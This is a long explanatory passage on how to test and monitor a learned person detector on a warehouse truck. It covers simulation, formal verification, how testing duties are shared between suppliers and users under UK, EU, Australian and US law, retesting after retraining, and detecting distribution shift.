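Simulation results are only as reliable as the simulator. TR 5469 recommends running the same scenes in simulation and in reality and comparing the results, but overall agreement can be misleading. Suppose the maker restages 200 simulated scenes with real people and the detector misses someone in 10 of them. A simulator that had predicted no misses would agree with reality in 190 of the 200 scenes, or 95 per cent, but would be useless for finding failures. The maker should check what share of the real misses the simulator predicted.

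A program can also search for failures automatically. It starts with a simulated scene where the detector finds a person, then changes the person's coat, the light or the angle a little at a time, keeping each change that lowers the detector's confidence. After enough steps, it may reach a scene where the detector misses the person. Testers should then stage that scene in a real aisle, because the miss may have been caused by a flaw in the simulator's graphics.

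None of these methods gives a failure rate on its own. An automated search deliberately looks for scenes in which the detector will fail, so 200 misses in 1,000 simulated encounters do not mean that the detector misses 20 per cent of people. Those scenes might make up 1 in 100 real encounters or 1 in 10 million. The maker can estimate a rate only if it draws the scenes with known probabilities and weights the results by how often each scene occurs in real use, as with the crouching people earlier. A search that finds no misses is also hard to interpret, since the detector may be good or the search may be poor.

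### How much of the network the tests exercised

Testers of ordinary software often measure coverage, the share of the program's code that ran during the tests. If a line that handles a blocked sensor never ran, nobody has tested it. Code coverage doesn't work for a neural network, because nearly all of the network's arithmetic runs for every image, so one photograph of an empty aisle could bring coverage close to 100 per cent.

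Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*. A neuron is one of the small calculating units in a network, and it counts as covered if at least one test image makes its output exceed a chosen threshold. The idea is that neurons the tests never activate might produce untested behaviour.

The evidence for neuron coverage is poor. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that generating tests to raise neuron coverage led to tests that found fewer defects and used less natural images. TR 5469 gives a likely reason. In ordinary software, the structure of the code roughly matches the structure of the problem, so a line that the tests never run often corresponds to an untested situation. The detector, however, may have no unit that corresponds to crouching. An inspector should therefore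 give little weight to a report of 95 per cent neuron coverage.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover an unlimited number of inputs at once. For an image model, the usual claim is that the model's answer will stay the same if no pixel in a given image is altered by more than a stated limit. A program called a verifier either proves this, finds an alteration within the limit that changes the answer, or runs out of time.

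Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, used one of the best verifiers on ten small networks that read handwritten digits and differed only in their random seeds. All ten were about 99.5 per cent accurate, but they differed greatly in how often the verifier could prove them robust. At one level of change to the images, it could do so for an average of 54 per cent of the test images, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between networks.

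The experiment also illustrates the problem of scale. The networks had four layers, and each image was 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers. Even so, the verifier had up to five minutes per image on part of a powerful graphics processor. A colour image from a high-definition camera contains about 6.2 million numbers, nearly 8,000 times as many. Researchers have verified somewhat larger networks, but the truck's detector is well beyond the scale of this experiment.

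The claim is also much too narrow for the truck. A proof about tiny changes to one photograph of a person in a vest does not cover a photograph of the same person without the vest. A general proof would need a mathematical definition of every image that contains a person, and the maker trained a detector because nobody could write that definition.

Exhaustive checking works better for the ordinary code around the model. The truck brakes if the detector finds the person in at least 5 of 10 images. Ten images allow only 1,024 possible patterns of detections and misses, so the maker can check that the braking rule handles every one correctly.

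### Whether a good process can replace missing tests

Makers of conventional safety software already rely on process evidence where testing is insufficient. Pai explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid using failure probabilities for software. Instead, they require more rigorous development when a failure would have worse consequences, and aim to find and correct design mistakes. Butler and Finelli showed that testing could not establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion missions for such software. On this view, rejecting the same kind of evidence for a learned detector would be inconsistent. TR 5469 partly supports this view, recommending that the development process be examined because testing of learned components is not always complete.

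The comparison has a weakness, however. A reviewer of conventional software can read the code, so reviewing the process includes reviewing the product, but nobody can read a detector's behaviour in its parameters. TR 5469 states that even with well-designed data there is "no guarantee" that training will produce the intended behaviour.

The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is the strongest evidence against relying on process alone. All 50 copies came from the same data and procedure, so an auditor who examined only those would have given every copy the same verdict, yet the copies behaved differently on altered images. Training details that look unimportant can also matter. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, an earlier message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin cites Cambridge researchers who produced networks with different behaviour from the same training data by changing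 its order.

A better process can narrow these differences. If the maker adds enough examples of people without vests to the training data, relying on vests will no longer fit the data, and fewer versions should rely on them. Evidence about the process could also raise the starting confidence in the conservative Bayesian method and so shorten the test, but somebody would have to show that the process deserves that confidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least nine in ten detectors from a process are good, the maker would need 29 earlier detectors from the same process, all proven good in use. Few makers are likely to have such a record, and a change in the process would weaken it.

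Pai expects aviation regulators to require both rigorous development of learned components and numerical limits on their failures. This approach makes sense for the truck too, because a bad test result counts against a component however carefully it was developed, and a poor process can make even a good result worthless. For example, if test data leaks into the training data, a component can pass without a single miss just by memorizing the answers.

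Kindermann (2025) heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and belongs to the group drafting TS 22440. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, he makes a practical case for a development process in which AI developers manage their requirements and versions properly, instead of feeding in data and being satisfied when the system behaves well. He also expects that engineers may one day have to defend not using AI that would have prevented an accident. This is a fair warning against demanding proof that no detector could provide, but it supports using a detector only where there is evidence that it prevents accidents.

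The maker can test the truck's target of 1 miss in 1,000 directly, so the dispute matters mainly for much stricter targets and for rare combinations that the maker can't stage often enough. The IET guidance suggests applying existing safety standards where possible or, failing that, justifying equivalent principles. If neither is possible, it suggests restricting AI to areas that do not affect safety. For the truck, this restriction would mean having a laser scanner stop it, using a rule that an examiner can read, and using the detector only to slow it earlier.

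## Dividing the testing between suppliers and users

The company that collected the training data can check them most easily, but the truck's maker may have bought its detector from someone else. Suppose a developer trains a general image model on millions of photographs, and a second firm trains that model further on warehouse video to detect people. The truck's maker buys the detector and builds it in, and a warehouse operator buys the trucks. Each of these four companies can run tests that the others can't, and none of them sees everything that affects whether a truck stops.

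| Company | What it can test | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | How well the model recognises people and objects in photographs | The warehouse, the truck, or that anyone will use the model for safety |
| Detector firm | How often the detector misses people in its own warehouse video | The general model's training data, and the finished truck's brakes and camera position |
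| Truck's maker | The complete truck in staged encounters | Both sets of training data, and how many earlier versions failed |
| Warehouse operator | The truck with its own staff, aisles and lighting | The training data, and often the maker's test results |

The first developer's test results are the least useful to the others because further training changes the model's parameters, so testing the general model does not test the detector. The operator sees the encounters that matter most, about 1,000 a year for each truck, but only after the trucks have started working among its staff.

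### Relying on another company's tests

Under section 6(6) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a company need not repeat tests or research that others have done, "in so far as it is reasonable" to rely on the results. The truck's maker therefore cannot use this exemption for wheelchair users if nobody has tested the detector with them. The words "in so far as" also allow partial reliance, so the maker could accept the detector firm's figures for people who walk upright and run its own tests with people who crouch.

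Since section 6 doesn't oblige the supplier of an article to disclose its test results, the maker should make disclosure a condition of the purchase. It would find it hard to defend relying on results it had never seen.

Each party in the supply chain can also wrongly assume that its supplier has covered a risk. The operator may assume that the truck's maker tested with crouching people, while the maker assumes that the detector firm did. The detector firm may assume that the general model learned about crouching from its millions of photographs. Any of the three could find the gap by asking how many encounters with crouching people its supplier had tested.

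### When the people, cameras or sites were different

Suppose the detector firm reports 2,995 encounters without a miss, all filmed with a camera 1.5 metres above the floor, and the truck's maker mounts the camera at 0.5 metres. The result might still hold at the lower height, but the earlier eye-disease and sepsis examples give the maker reason to doubt it. Because neither of those models detected people, the examples justify checking the supplier's result but don't justify discarding it.

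The maker could stage 299 encounters with the lower camera for about £6,000. If the detector missed nobody, the maker could be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below 1 in 100. That would rule out a drastic loss of performance, but 1 in 100 is still ten times the permitted rate.

The supplier's results can help close the rest of the gap if the maker uses them as a starting belief in the conservative Bayesian method. But the shorter tests calculated earlier depended on strong confidence in a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and the detector firm's 2,995 encounters support a limit of only 1 in 1,000, even for the higher camera. To be that confident, the maker would need other evidence, such as the record of similar detectors on similar trucks. Relying on the supplier's results will therefore usually shorten the maker's test instead of replacing it.

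Differences between people can matter even more than differences between cameras. If the supplier's test left out a group that accounts for 5 per cent of encounters, and the detector misses 1 in 50 of those encounters, that group alone brings the overall miss rate to the permitted limit (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). The maker therefore has to do its own testing on that group.

If the detector firm keeps its training data secret, the maker can still rely on the firm's testing, but with more difficulty. Test encounters with newly recruited volunteers measure the miss rate even when the maker has no access to the data. However, the maker can't count how many training recordings show people without high-visibility vests, so it loses guidance on where to test. The firm could supply that count without sharing any images, or let an independent laboratory inspect the data in confidence. If the firm refuses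 both, the maker should run the paired vest test itself, because the firm's test may have the same gaps as its training data.

### Control, written undertakings and imports

Section 6(7) limits each company's duties to matters within its control. The detector firm doesn't control where the truck's maker mounts the camera, and the maker doesn't control how the detector firm collects its data. But the maker does control whether to install the detector, so the secrecy of the data should not excuse the maker from testing the truck. Under section 6(3), a company that installs equipment at the warehouse must separately ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its method of installation creates no danger. The operator, as an employer, owes its staff a general duty of safety under section 2.

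Section 6(8) lets a supplier pass on part of its duty if the customer undertakes in writing to take "specified steps" sufficient to make the article safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. The truck's maker might promise the detector firm that it will add a laser scanner, keep the truck below 2 metres per second and stage 2,995 encounters before the first sale. A licence term that merely makes the customer "responsible for safety" probably would not count, because it specifies no steps.

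The undertaking relieves the supplier of the safety duty only to a reasonable extent. Because the testing duty depends on the safety duty, it should shrink too. The duty to provide information remains in full, so the detector firm must still tell the maker what use it tested the detector for. It also matters whether the customer can do what it promises. A warehouse operator can credibly promise to clean the lenses every shift, but its promise to verify the miss rate counts for little if it has no means of doing so.

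Importers get less relief, because under subsection (8A) neither lack of control nor a customer's undertaking excuses them from their duties over anything that a foreign designer or manufacturer did or controlled. A British dealer that imports finished trucks can't argue that someone else was responsible for the design. However, subsection (8A) doesn't affect subsection (6), so the dealer can still rely on the foreign maker's tests where that is reasonable. Obtaining those tests is therefore its best protection. The same applies to a British truck maker that imports a camera unit with the detector already loaded. If it downloads the detector as a file instead, the earlier question of whether a file is an "article" arises again.

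### Certifying a part for assumed conditions

Engineers often have to certify a part before they know which machine it will go into. Those who follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, call such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down the conditions and safety requirements it assumes, then develops and tests the part against them. The buyer has to check that each assumption is true of its product, and if one isn't, change the product or reassess the part. Suppliers that follow the industrial standard IEC 61508 similarly provide a safety manual with the conditions for using the part.

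The user's share of the testing is easy to neglect. Suppose the detector firm certifies that its detector recognises people from 6 metres away, assuming a truck speed of 2 metres per second, and the truck maker then raises the speed to 3 metres per second. The detector needs half a second to find the person in five images, by which time the person is only 4.5 metres away. With the same brakes, the truck rolls another 1.5 metres before they take hold, which leaves 3 metres to stop when it needs 4.5. It would reach the person at about 1.7 metres per second, although everything in the certificate was still correct.

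The practice suits conventional parts better than learned ones because the makers of conventional parts know which conditions matter. A relay's supplier can list voltage, temperature and number of operations with some confidence that the list is complete. The detector firm can list camera height and brightness, but it won't list vests if it doesn't know that its detector relies on them. The truck's maker could check every assumption on the sheet and still have an unsafe truck, so it has to test the complete truck as well.

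### What suppliers must disclose under the AI Act

The AI Act has more specific rules than section 6 on sharing information between companies. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, component or service for it. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that this covers suppliers as well as the businesses that operate high-risk systems. *Recital 88* includes companies that supply training, retraining or testing, so an outside laboratory could be covered too.

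A different rule applies when a company turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a camera system for counting shoppers as a safety device. That company becomes the system's provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing and validation. These duties are close to what the truck's maker needs, and since July 2026 the Act has allowed fines for breaching them.

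Both rules have large exceptions. The original provider owes nothing if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a line in the licence may be enough to do this. The requirement for a written agreement does not cover components that a company offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Nannini and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A free model that only recognises objects in images might not qualify, so a detector firm that builds on one might have no right to know how the developer trained it.

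The truck's maker may not benefit from Article 25, because most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists the parts of the Act that the Commission must reflect in its new machinery requirements, and Article 25 is not among them. The maker will therefore have to negotiate for the information. If the EU's AI Office uses its power to publish voluntary model contract terms, the maker could borrow wording from them.

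### New South Wales and the business that uses the software

New South Wales has placed a duty on users. In February 2026 the Australian state extended its work-safety law to "digital work systems", which the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such a system does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The definition avoids the British difficulty with "article", and the duty would cover a warehouse operator that uses the truck. A second new duty covers risks from software that allocates work, such as excessive workloads, and has little to do with the detector.

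The main duties had not started by June 2026. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, they will begin at least a month after the regulator publishes guidelines on a new power for union officials. The power will let an official who suspects a breach require the business to give reasonable help with inspecting the system. The maximum fine for a company that refuses is A$66,770, according to the law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, which also reports that the state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win office.

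Opinions differ on how much the law changes. Sophie Cotsis, the minister who took the bill through the lower house, said it clarified that managers are responsible for harm when they delegate tasks to an algorithm. Mallesons reports that many commentators thought the existing duty already covered this. Grellman and Duan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and workplace safety*, conclude that employers can't escape liability by blaming a software supplier. Even if that was already true, the explicit wording makes it harder for a warehouse operator to assume that only the supplier is responsible for the detector.

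The operator shares the testing burden with suppliers. NSW Resources' *Plant design registration* says that designers of plant must do any testing needed to ensure its safety. Safe Work Australia, the national body behind the model laws that the states adapt, says that designers of AI must also tell the businesses that use it about hazards they have identified and the controls needed. But HSF Kramer's *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations* raises the question of how far a business may trust an AI supplier's expertise, and finds the present rules unclear on responsibility. The new inspection power could expose this problem if a union official asks the operator to help inspect the detector and the operator has only a file it can't interpret.

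It makes sense to give the user a duty, because the operator knows who works in its aisles and can slow the trucks or take them out of service. A duty also gives the operator a reason to demand the maker's test results. But making every user prove the miss rate would be wasteful. If the fleet of 1,000 trucks went to 100 warehouses and each operator staged 2,995 encounters, they would spend about £6 million repeating a test that the maker could run once for £60,000. A site check of 149 encounters would cost each operator about £3,000 and have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a miss rate of 1 in 50. The operator could use it to look for local problems, such as glare from a loading door, and leave the proof of the overall rate to the maker.

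### What the next company needs

For the truck's maker to test properly, the detector firm would have to hand over at least the following, here with invented details:

- **Conditions of use**, in figures that the maker can measure, such as a camera height of 1.2 to 1.8 metres, a minimum brightness and a top speed of 2 metres per second.
- **Results by group**, as counts of people, encounters and misses. "All wheelchair users detected" sounds reassuring, but if it means 60 encounters with two people, it is very weak evidence. The firm should also disclose how many earlier versions failed the same test.
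- **Known failures**, such as the person in a silver rain cape in front of a film-wrapped pallet, with the recordings, so that the maker can stage the same scene with its own camera.
- **Notice of changes**, before the firm retrains the detector or starts from a different general model. Each version needs an identifier so that the maker can confirm it received the one the firm tested.

The maker in turn has to tell the operator what it needs to know, including the limits on lighting and speed and the failures found in the maker's own tests. The operator also needs advance notice of software updates, because Safe Work Australia advises businesses to review their safety measures before an update or other change that is likely to bring new risks.

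A supplier may hesitate to list failures, because the list proves that it knew about them. Section 6(10) of the British Act gives it a reason to disclose them, since anyone deciding whether it met its safety duty must take account of the relevant information it provided. A small truck maker may still get none of this information from a large developer. Relying on the developer's tests would then be hard to defend as reasonable, and the maker should plan to stage all 2,995 encounters itself, or add a laser scanner so that the truck relies less on the detector.

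## Testing again when the model or its surroundings change

A test result applies to one detector in one set of conditions, and both can change during a truck's working life. The maker may retrain the detector and send the new version to trucks already sold. A detector with continuing learning adjusts its parameters while it works. Even a detector whose parameters stay fixed can start missing more people if the warehouse buys dark uniforms or turns down the lights. The maker can plan its own retraining and test the new version before releasing it, but it may never learn of changes in the warehouse.

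### Why a retrained detector is in effect a new product

Suppose the maker tests its detector on 10,000 encounters and it misses 5 people, half the permitted rate. The maker adds new warehouse video to the training data, retrains the detector and runs the new version on the same encounters. It also misses 5 people, but they are pushing tall roll cages, whereas those the old version missed were wearing silver rain capes. The warehouse operator may have banned the capes after reading the maker's list of known failures. That ban no longer prevents any misses, and nobody has warned the staff about roll cages.

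Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Comparing total scores cannot reveal negative flips, because in the total each new error cancels out one that retraining fixed.

A repair to ordinary software can break something else, but the programmer can see which lines changed and which functions use them. Nobody can trace the effects of retraining a model in this way. D'Amour and colleagues found that even a different random seed can change how a model handles unusual images.

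### How often reversals happen

The closest measurements to the truck's case come from image classifiers. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, retrained classifiers to recognise additional categories and measured how errors on the original ones changed. In one experiment, the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent, but for 6.14 per cent of the photographs, the old version was right and the new one was wrong. Per 10,000 photographs, the retraining therefore corrected about 937 mistakes and introduced 614.

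About 28 per cent of the new version's mistakes were ones the old version had not made. By that measure, the truck example, in which all five misses are new, is worse than typical. But the classifier was wrong about more than a fifth of the photographs, and many of those were probably hard for any version. A detector that misses only 5 people in 10,000 has fewer such cases, so a larger share of its misses could be new.

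Developers can reduce reversals during training. Ricci and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was right, and adjusted the scoring to keep the original categories clearly separated from the added ones. In a second experiment, this cut reversals from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent without raising the overall error rate. The truck's maker can ask its developers to do something similar, but it would still have to look for the remaining reversals. It can't look only at borderline cases, because even answers the old version gave with high confidence can reverse.

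Updating a language model can also make it fail at tasks the old version handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small, freely downloadable models. On one programming test, they examined 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved, depending on the update. The new version failed 10 to 17 of them, at least 8 per cent in every update. On one school arithmetic problem, the old version correctly calculated a teacher's weekly takings as $7,425, but the new version answered $2,925.

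If the maker could predict which encounters would reverse, it could retest only those. Sheng and Lu tried several predictors, including the new model's confidence and how far the update had shifted its probabilities. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler arithmetic, while the size of the shift more often helped on harder mathematics and programming. Combining predictors rarely helped. Sheng and Lu tested only language models, so a good predictor for detectors may exist, but the maker should test any such predictor before relying on it.

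The study also tried sending the riskiest questions back to the old version. The truck could run both versions on every image and brake if either finds a person. That would eliminate all ten misses in the opening example, but it would take about twice the computing power, and the truck would stop for both versions' false alarms.

### Which earlier results carry over

Retraining changes the detector but not the rest of the truck, so much of the earlier evidence remains valid.

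| Earlier evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of the brakes and camera mounting | Still valid if the parts are the same |
| Check of the rule that brakes after 5 detections in 10 images | Still valid if the rule and the number of images are the same |
| Operational profile | Still valid, because it describes the warehouse |
| Miss rates, overall and for each group | Test again |
| List of known failures | Stage each one again, and look for new ones |
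| How often the laser scanner catches people the detector misses | Test again |

The braking rule depends on the detector's speed as well as the rule's logic. If the new detector is larger and can process only 6 images a second instead of 10, it has to find the person in 5 of those 6 images to trigger braking.

The scanner result is easy to overlook when the detector is replaced, because the scanner itself hasn't changed. Suppose the scanner caught nine out of ten of the people the old detector missed, mostly because those people wore dark but solid clothing. If the new detector misses people behind roll cages, and the cages also block the scanner's view, the scanner may catch hardly any of them.

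A fresh test of 2,995 encounters costs about £60,000, so monthly updates would cost £720,000 a year. The maker can save most of that by running the new version in shadow mode on trucks it has already sold, while the old version stays in control. At 1,000 encounters per truck per year, 100 trucks would collect 2,995 in about 11 days. The maker could also use the log to identify reversals directly, meaning encounters in which the old version detected somebody and the new one did not.

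This evidence is easy to collect but incomplete. The encounters repeatedly involve the same staff, the log omits anyone whom both versions missed, and small groups still need staged tests.

### When EU law requires a new assessment

The European Union's Machinery Regulation uses the term "substantial modification" for certain changes to a machine that is already on the market or in use. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including conformity assessment. The change can be physical or digital, but it has to meet three conditions:

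- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- it requires either guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

Retraining that the maker planned does not meet the first condition, even if the new detector misses twice as many people. Unplanned retraining may not meet the third. If a warehouse operator retrains the detector on its own video and makes it worse, the obvious remedy is to train it again, which is neither a guard nor a stability measure. The change would count if the remedy were to wire a laser scanner into the stopping system. The definition works well when someone lengthens a crane's arm, but for a detector the legal result depends on the remedy rather than the danger.

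Two other provisions partly fill this gap. For trucks still in production, Article 10(4) requires the manufacturer to take adequate account of changes in design or characteristics. For trucks already sold, Article 10(9) requires the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall them immediately once it has reason to believe that they do not conform. The manufacturer therefore has to fix a bad update, but neither paragraph expressly requires it to test the update before sending it.

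A manufacturer still needs to test an update that it planned in advance. The regulation defines a machine's lifetime to include digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, which suggests that the original risk assessment should cover them. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid reassessment by announcing that it will retrain the detector every quarter. But nobody can assess a version that doesn't exist yet, so the original assessment would have to specify the tests that each future version must pass.

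The AI Act has a broader trigger than the Machinery Regulation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 43*. Under paragraph 4, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same business goes on using it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. The change need not involve guards or stability. A planned change is exempt only if the provider planned it in the initial assessment itself, whereas the Machinery Regulation requires only that the manufacturer foresaw or planned it.

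Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn. The provider must have determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, it must also have assessed them during the initial assessment. Read literally, this exemption does not cover a frozen detector that the maker retrains in its own office. But that retraining can still be exempt under the definition of substantial modification if the initial assessment covered it.

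It is still unclear when routine retraining counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) illustrates this with a hiring tool that the employer regularly retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, and whose performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. The answer may depend on what the first assessment covered, so providers have a strategic choice about how broad to make that assessment. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

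A planned update can also make a different system less safe. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate surgical risk and another, whose alarm thresholds depend on those risk scores, to warn when patients on the ward are deteriorating. A routine update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients but changes what a high score means, so the ward alarm may get worse although nobody has changed it. The same could happen if another supplier's software slowed the truck whenever the detector reported low confidence. If the detector reported higher confidence for the same images after retraining, the software would slow the truck less often.

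Article 43(4) does not apply directly to the truck, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where that article applies directly. By August 2028, the Commission must make additions to the Machinery Regulation that reflect a list of AI Act provisions, but Article 43 is not on the list. The additions can amend only the regulation's Annex III, so they can't widen its definition of substantial modification in Article 3. The list does include the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. It also includes Article 17, on quality management, which requires procedures for managing modifications. The Commission could use Article 17 to require tests of retrained models, but it is not obliged to.

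### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can approve changes to a medical device before the maker has made them. The maker includes a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again. Congress put this arrangement into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The plan has three parts, which for the truck's detector might look like this:

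1. Description of modifications. The maker will retrain the detector every quarter on new video from indoor warehouses, keeping the same type of network and the same camera. It will not extend the use to outdoor yards.
2. Modification protocol. The maker sets out how it will manage the data, retrain the detector, evaluate it and release the update. A new version must have no misses in 2,995 fresh encounters, in 150 encounters with each group, or in a repeat of any known failure.
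3. Impact assessment. The maker weighs the benefits of retraining against risks such as reversals, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

If a version fails, the maker doesn't release it. Switching to a thermal camera would be outside the plan, so the maker would have to apply again.

The main advantage of such a plan is that an outside reviewer agrees to the test before anyone knows which versions will pass. But a plan that only required each version to be "no worse on average" would let through the detector that finds people in capes and misses people with roll cages. Each update also gives a bad detector another chance to pass by luck, so a plan that allows frequent updates needs a stricter test for each one.

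The FDA accepted an early plan in 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority had a plan. Many of those devices are older than the law, so the low share is weak evidence about whether makers find the plans useful.

### The American material-change rule

American makers of children's products must test again after a "material change", which is any change, planned or not, that could affect compliance. If similar rules covered the truck and set a maximum miss rate, almost any retraining would count as a material change, because a maker exercising due care knows that retraining can raise the miss rate, but the maker would not have to repeat the brake tests.

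The retesting rule is much weaker where no safety rule covers the behaviour. The established toy rules cover hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and lead. If the maker of a talking bear replaces its language model, the bear may start telling children where to find matches, but its compliance with those rules would not change. The new model would therefore not count as a material change, even though it could affect a child's safety more than a new supplier of buttons.

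In Britain, section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 doesn't list the changes that require a new test, but the maker can hardly know whether a retrained detector is safe without testing it.

### Models that keep learning

If a detector keeps learning after it passes the test, the version in use a month later may no longer be the one that was tested. If 1,000 trucks each adjust their own detectors, there will soon be 1,000 different detectors, and testing one provides little evidence about the others. Testing each once with 2,995 encounters would cost about £60 million, and the results would go out of date as the trucks continued to learn.

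Nannini and colleagues apply this objection to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out chains of actions with little human involvement. They note that earlier legal scholars found that the AI Act's assumption of a static risk profile fits poorly with systems that adapt. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An assessment that covers only behaviour on the day of the test can't support a claim about later behaviour that nobody can reconstruct.

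The maker can, however, confine the learning to limits it has tested, as Article 43(4) assumes. Suppose the detector gives each image a score and counts a detection when the score exceeds a threshold. The truck may adjust only this threshold, between 0.3 and 0.5, to suit the warehouse. Raising the threshold can only remove detections, so 0.5 is the worst case for missing people. A test at 0.5 then covers every permitted setting, as a worst-case test does for a machine guard. The maker can test for false alarms at 0.3.

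The same reasoning fails if the truck can adjust all of the detector's parameters, because no setting is known to be the worst. The maker can still limit what the learning can do, for example by keeping a frozen detector in control of the brakes and adding a learning detector that can make the truck stop but never prevent it from stopping. However badly the second detector learned, the truck would miss no more people than it would with the frozen detector alone in the same conditions. The truck might stop so often for shadows that staff switched the system off, so the maker would have to limit false alarms too.

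Another approach is to let the truck learn freely but test each new version on a set of recorded encounters before it takes control. This is weaker, because each test would use the same recordings and the detector might eventually overfit to them.

The objection therefore applies to unrestricted learning, but not to learning within tested limits. However, a system can learn little within limits that are easy to test. For example, a truck that can only adjust a threshold will never learn to recognise people behind roll cages. To add that ability, the maker would have to retrain the detector and test it again.

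### When the warehouse changes and the model does not

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. For the truck, people may look different to the camera because of new uniforms or lighting. The same situations may also occur in different proportions, as when workers start picking goods from low shelves and crouch more often.

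The maker can often notice a shift before it has counted any misses. Suppose 10 per cent of the test encounters took place below a certain brightness, but 15 of the last 50 encounters in a customer's warehouse did. If the warehouse conditions matched the test, the chance of 15 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. Ten trucks have 50 encounters in about two days. The maker can also compare the height of detected people, the colours in the image, and the detector's scores in this way.

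A shift is a reason to test again, but it doesn't prove danger, since the detector may work well in dimmer light. Assuming that the detector is safe because its statistics look normal is a more serious mistake, since people it never finds don't appear in them. If it stopped detecting half the staff, the log would look like that of a quieter warehouse. The maker needs a count from another source, such as the laser scanner, to tell whether the detector is missing people or fewer people are there.

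For each encounter, the truck should record the time and place, the software version, the brightness, when the detector found the person, and whether something else stopped the truck. It should save the video whenever the scanner or an emergency button stopped the truck first. The operator should add near misses that staff report. The total number of encounters is needed to judge the number of misses, because five misses in 1,000 encounters is ten times the rate of five in 10,000. In the forklift story that Social Europe published, such records would have helped narrow down the cause, although they would not explain why the model missed somebody.

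### How long a rise in misses stays hidden

Suppose the detector normally misses 1 person in 2,000, and new uniforms raise that to 1 in 500, twice the permitted rate. The maker reviews the records after every 2,500 encounters and investigates if it finds 4 or more misses. It expects an average of 1.25 misses per review at the old rate and 5 at the new one.

If nothing has changed, this rule raises a false alarm in about 4 per cent of reviews. If the miss rate has risen, the first review has a 73 per cent chance of detecting it, and the first two together have a 93 per cent chance. How long that takes depends on how many trucks the change affects:

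| Trucks affected | Time for 2,500 encounters, if the maker records every miss | Time for equally strong evidence, if it records only incapacitating injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 years | 2,500 years |
| 10, in one warehouse | 3 months | 250 years |
| 1,000, the whole fleet | about a day | 2.5 years |

The last column uses the earlier assumption that 1 miss in 1,000 causes an incapacitating injury. A maker that waits for accident reports could leave a faulty update on the whole fleet for years before it had enough reports to detect the fault, and reports from a single warehouse would never be enough.

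Even with good records, a local change can take months to detect. In the warehouse with ten trucks, the trucks would fail to stop for about five people before the first review, and about ten before the second. Reviewing more often would help a little, but a maker that investigated every miss would mostly be investigating misses that happened by chance. A weekly check with ten staged encounters would probably reveal a camera that had come loose, but it would have only a 2 per cent chance of revealing a miss rate of 1 in 500. Comparing brightness and clothing with the test data is faster, as long as the maker thought to record the feature that changed.

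### When to roll back, withdraw or warn

The maker should decide before release what it will do at each level of evidence, because waiting for proof makes sense only when acting is expensive. Lowering the trucks' speed for a week costs little, so one unexplained miss may be enough to justify it. Returning to the previous version of the detector costs only slightly more, and 4 misses in 2,500 encounters would justify it. Recalling the whole fleet requires stronger evidence, such as a failure that the maker can reproduce but cannot correct remotely.

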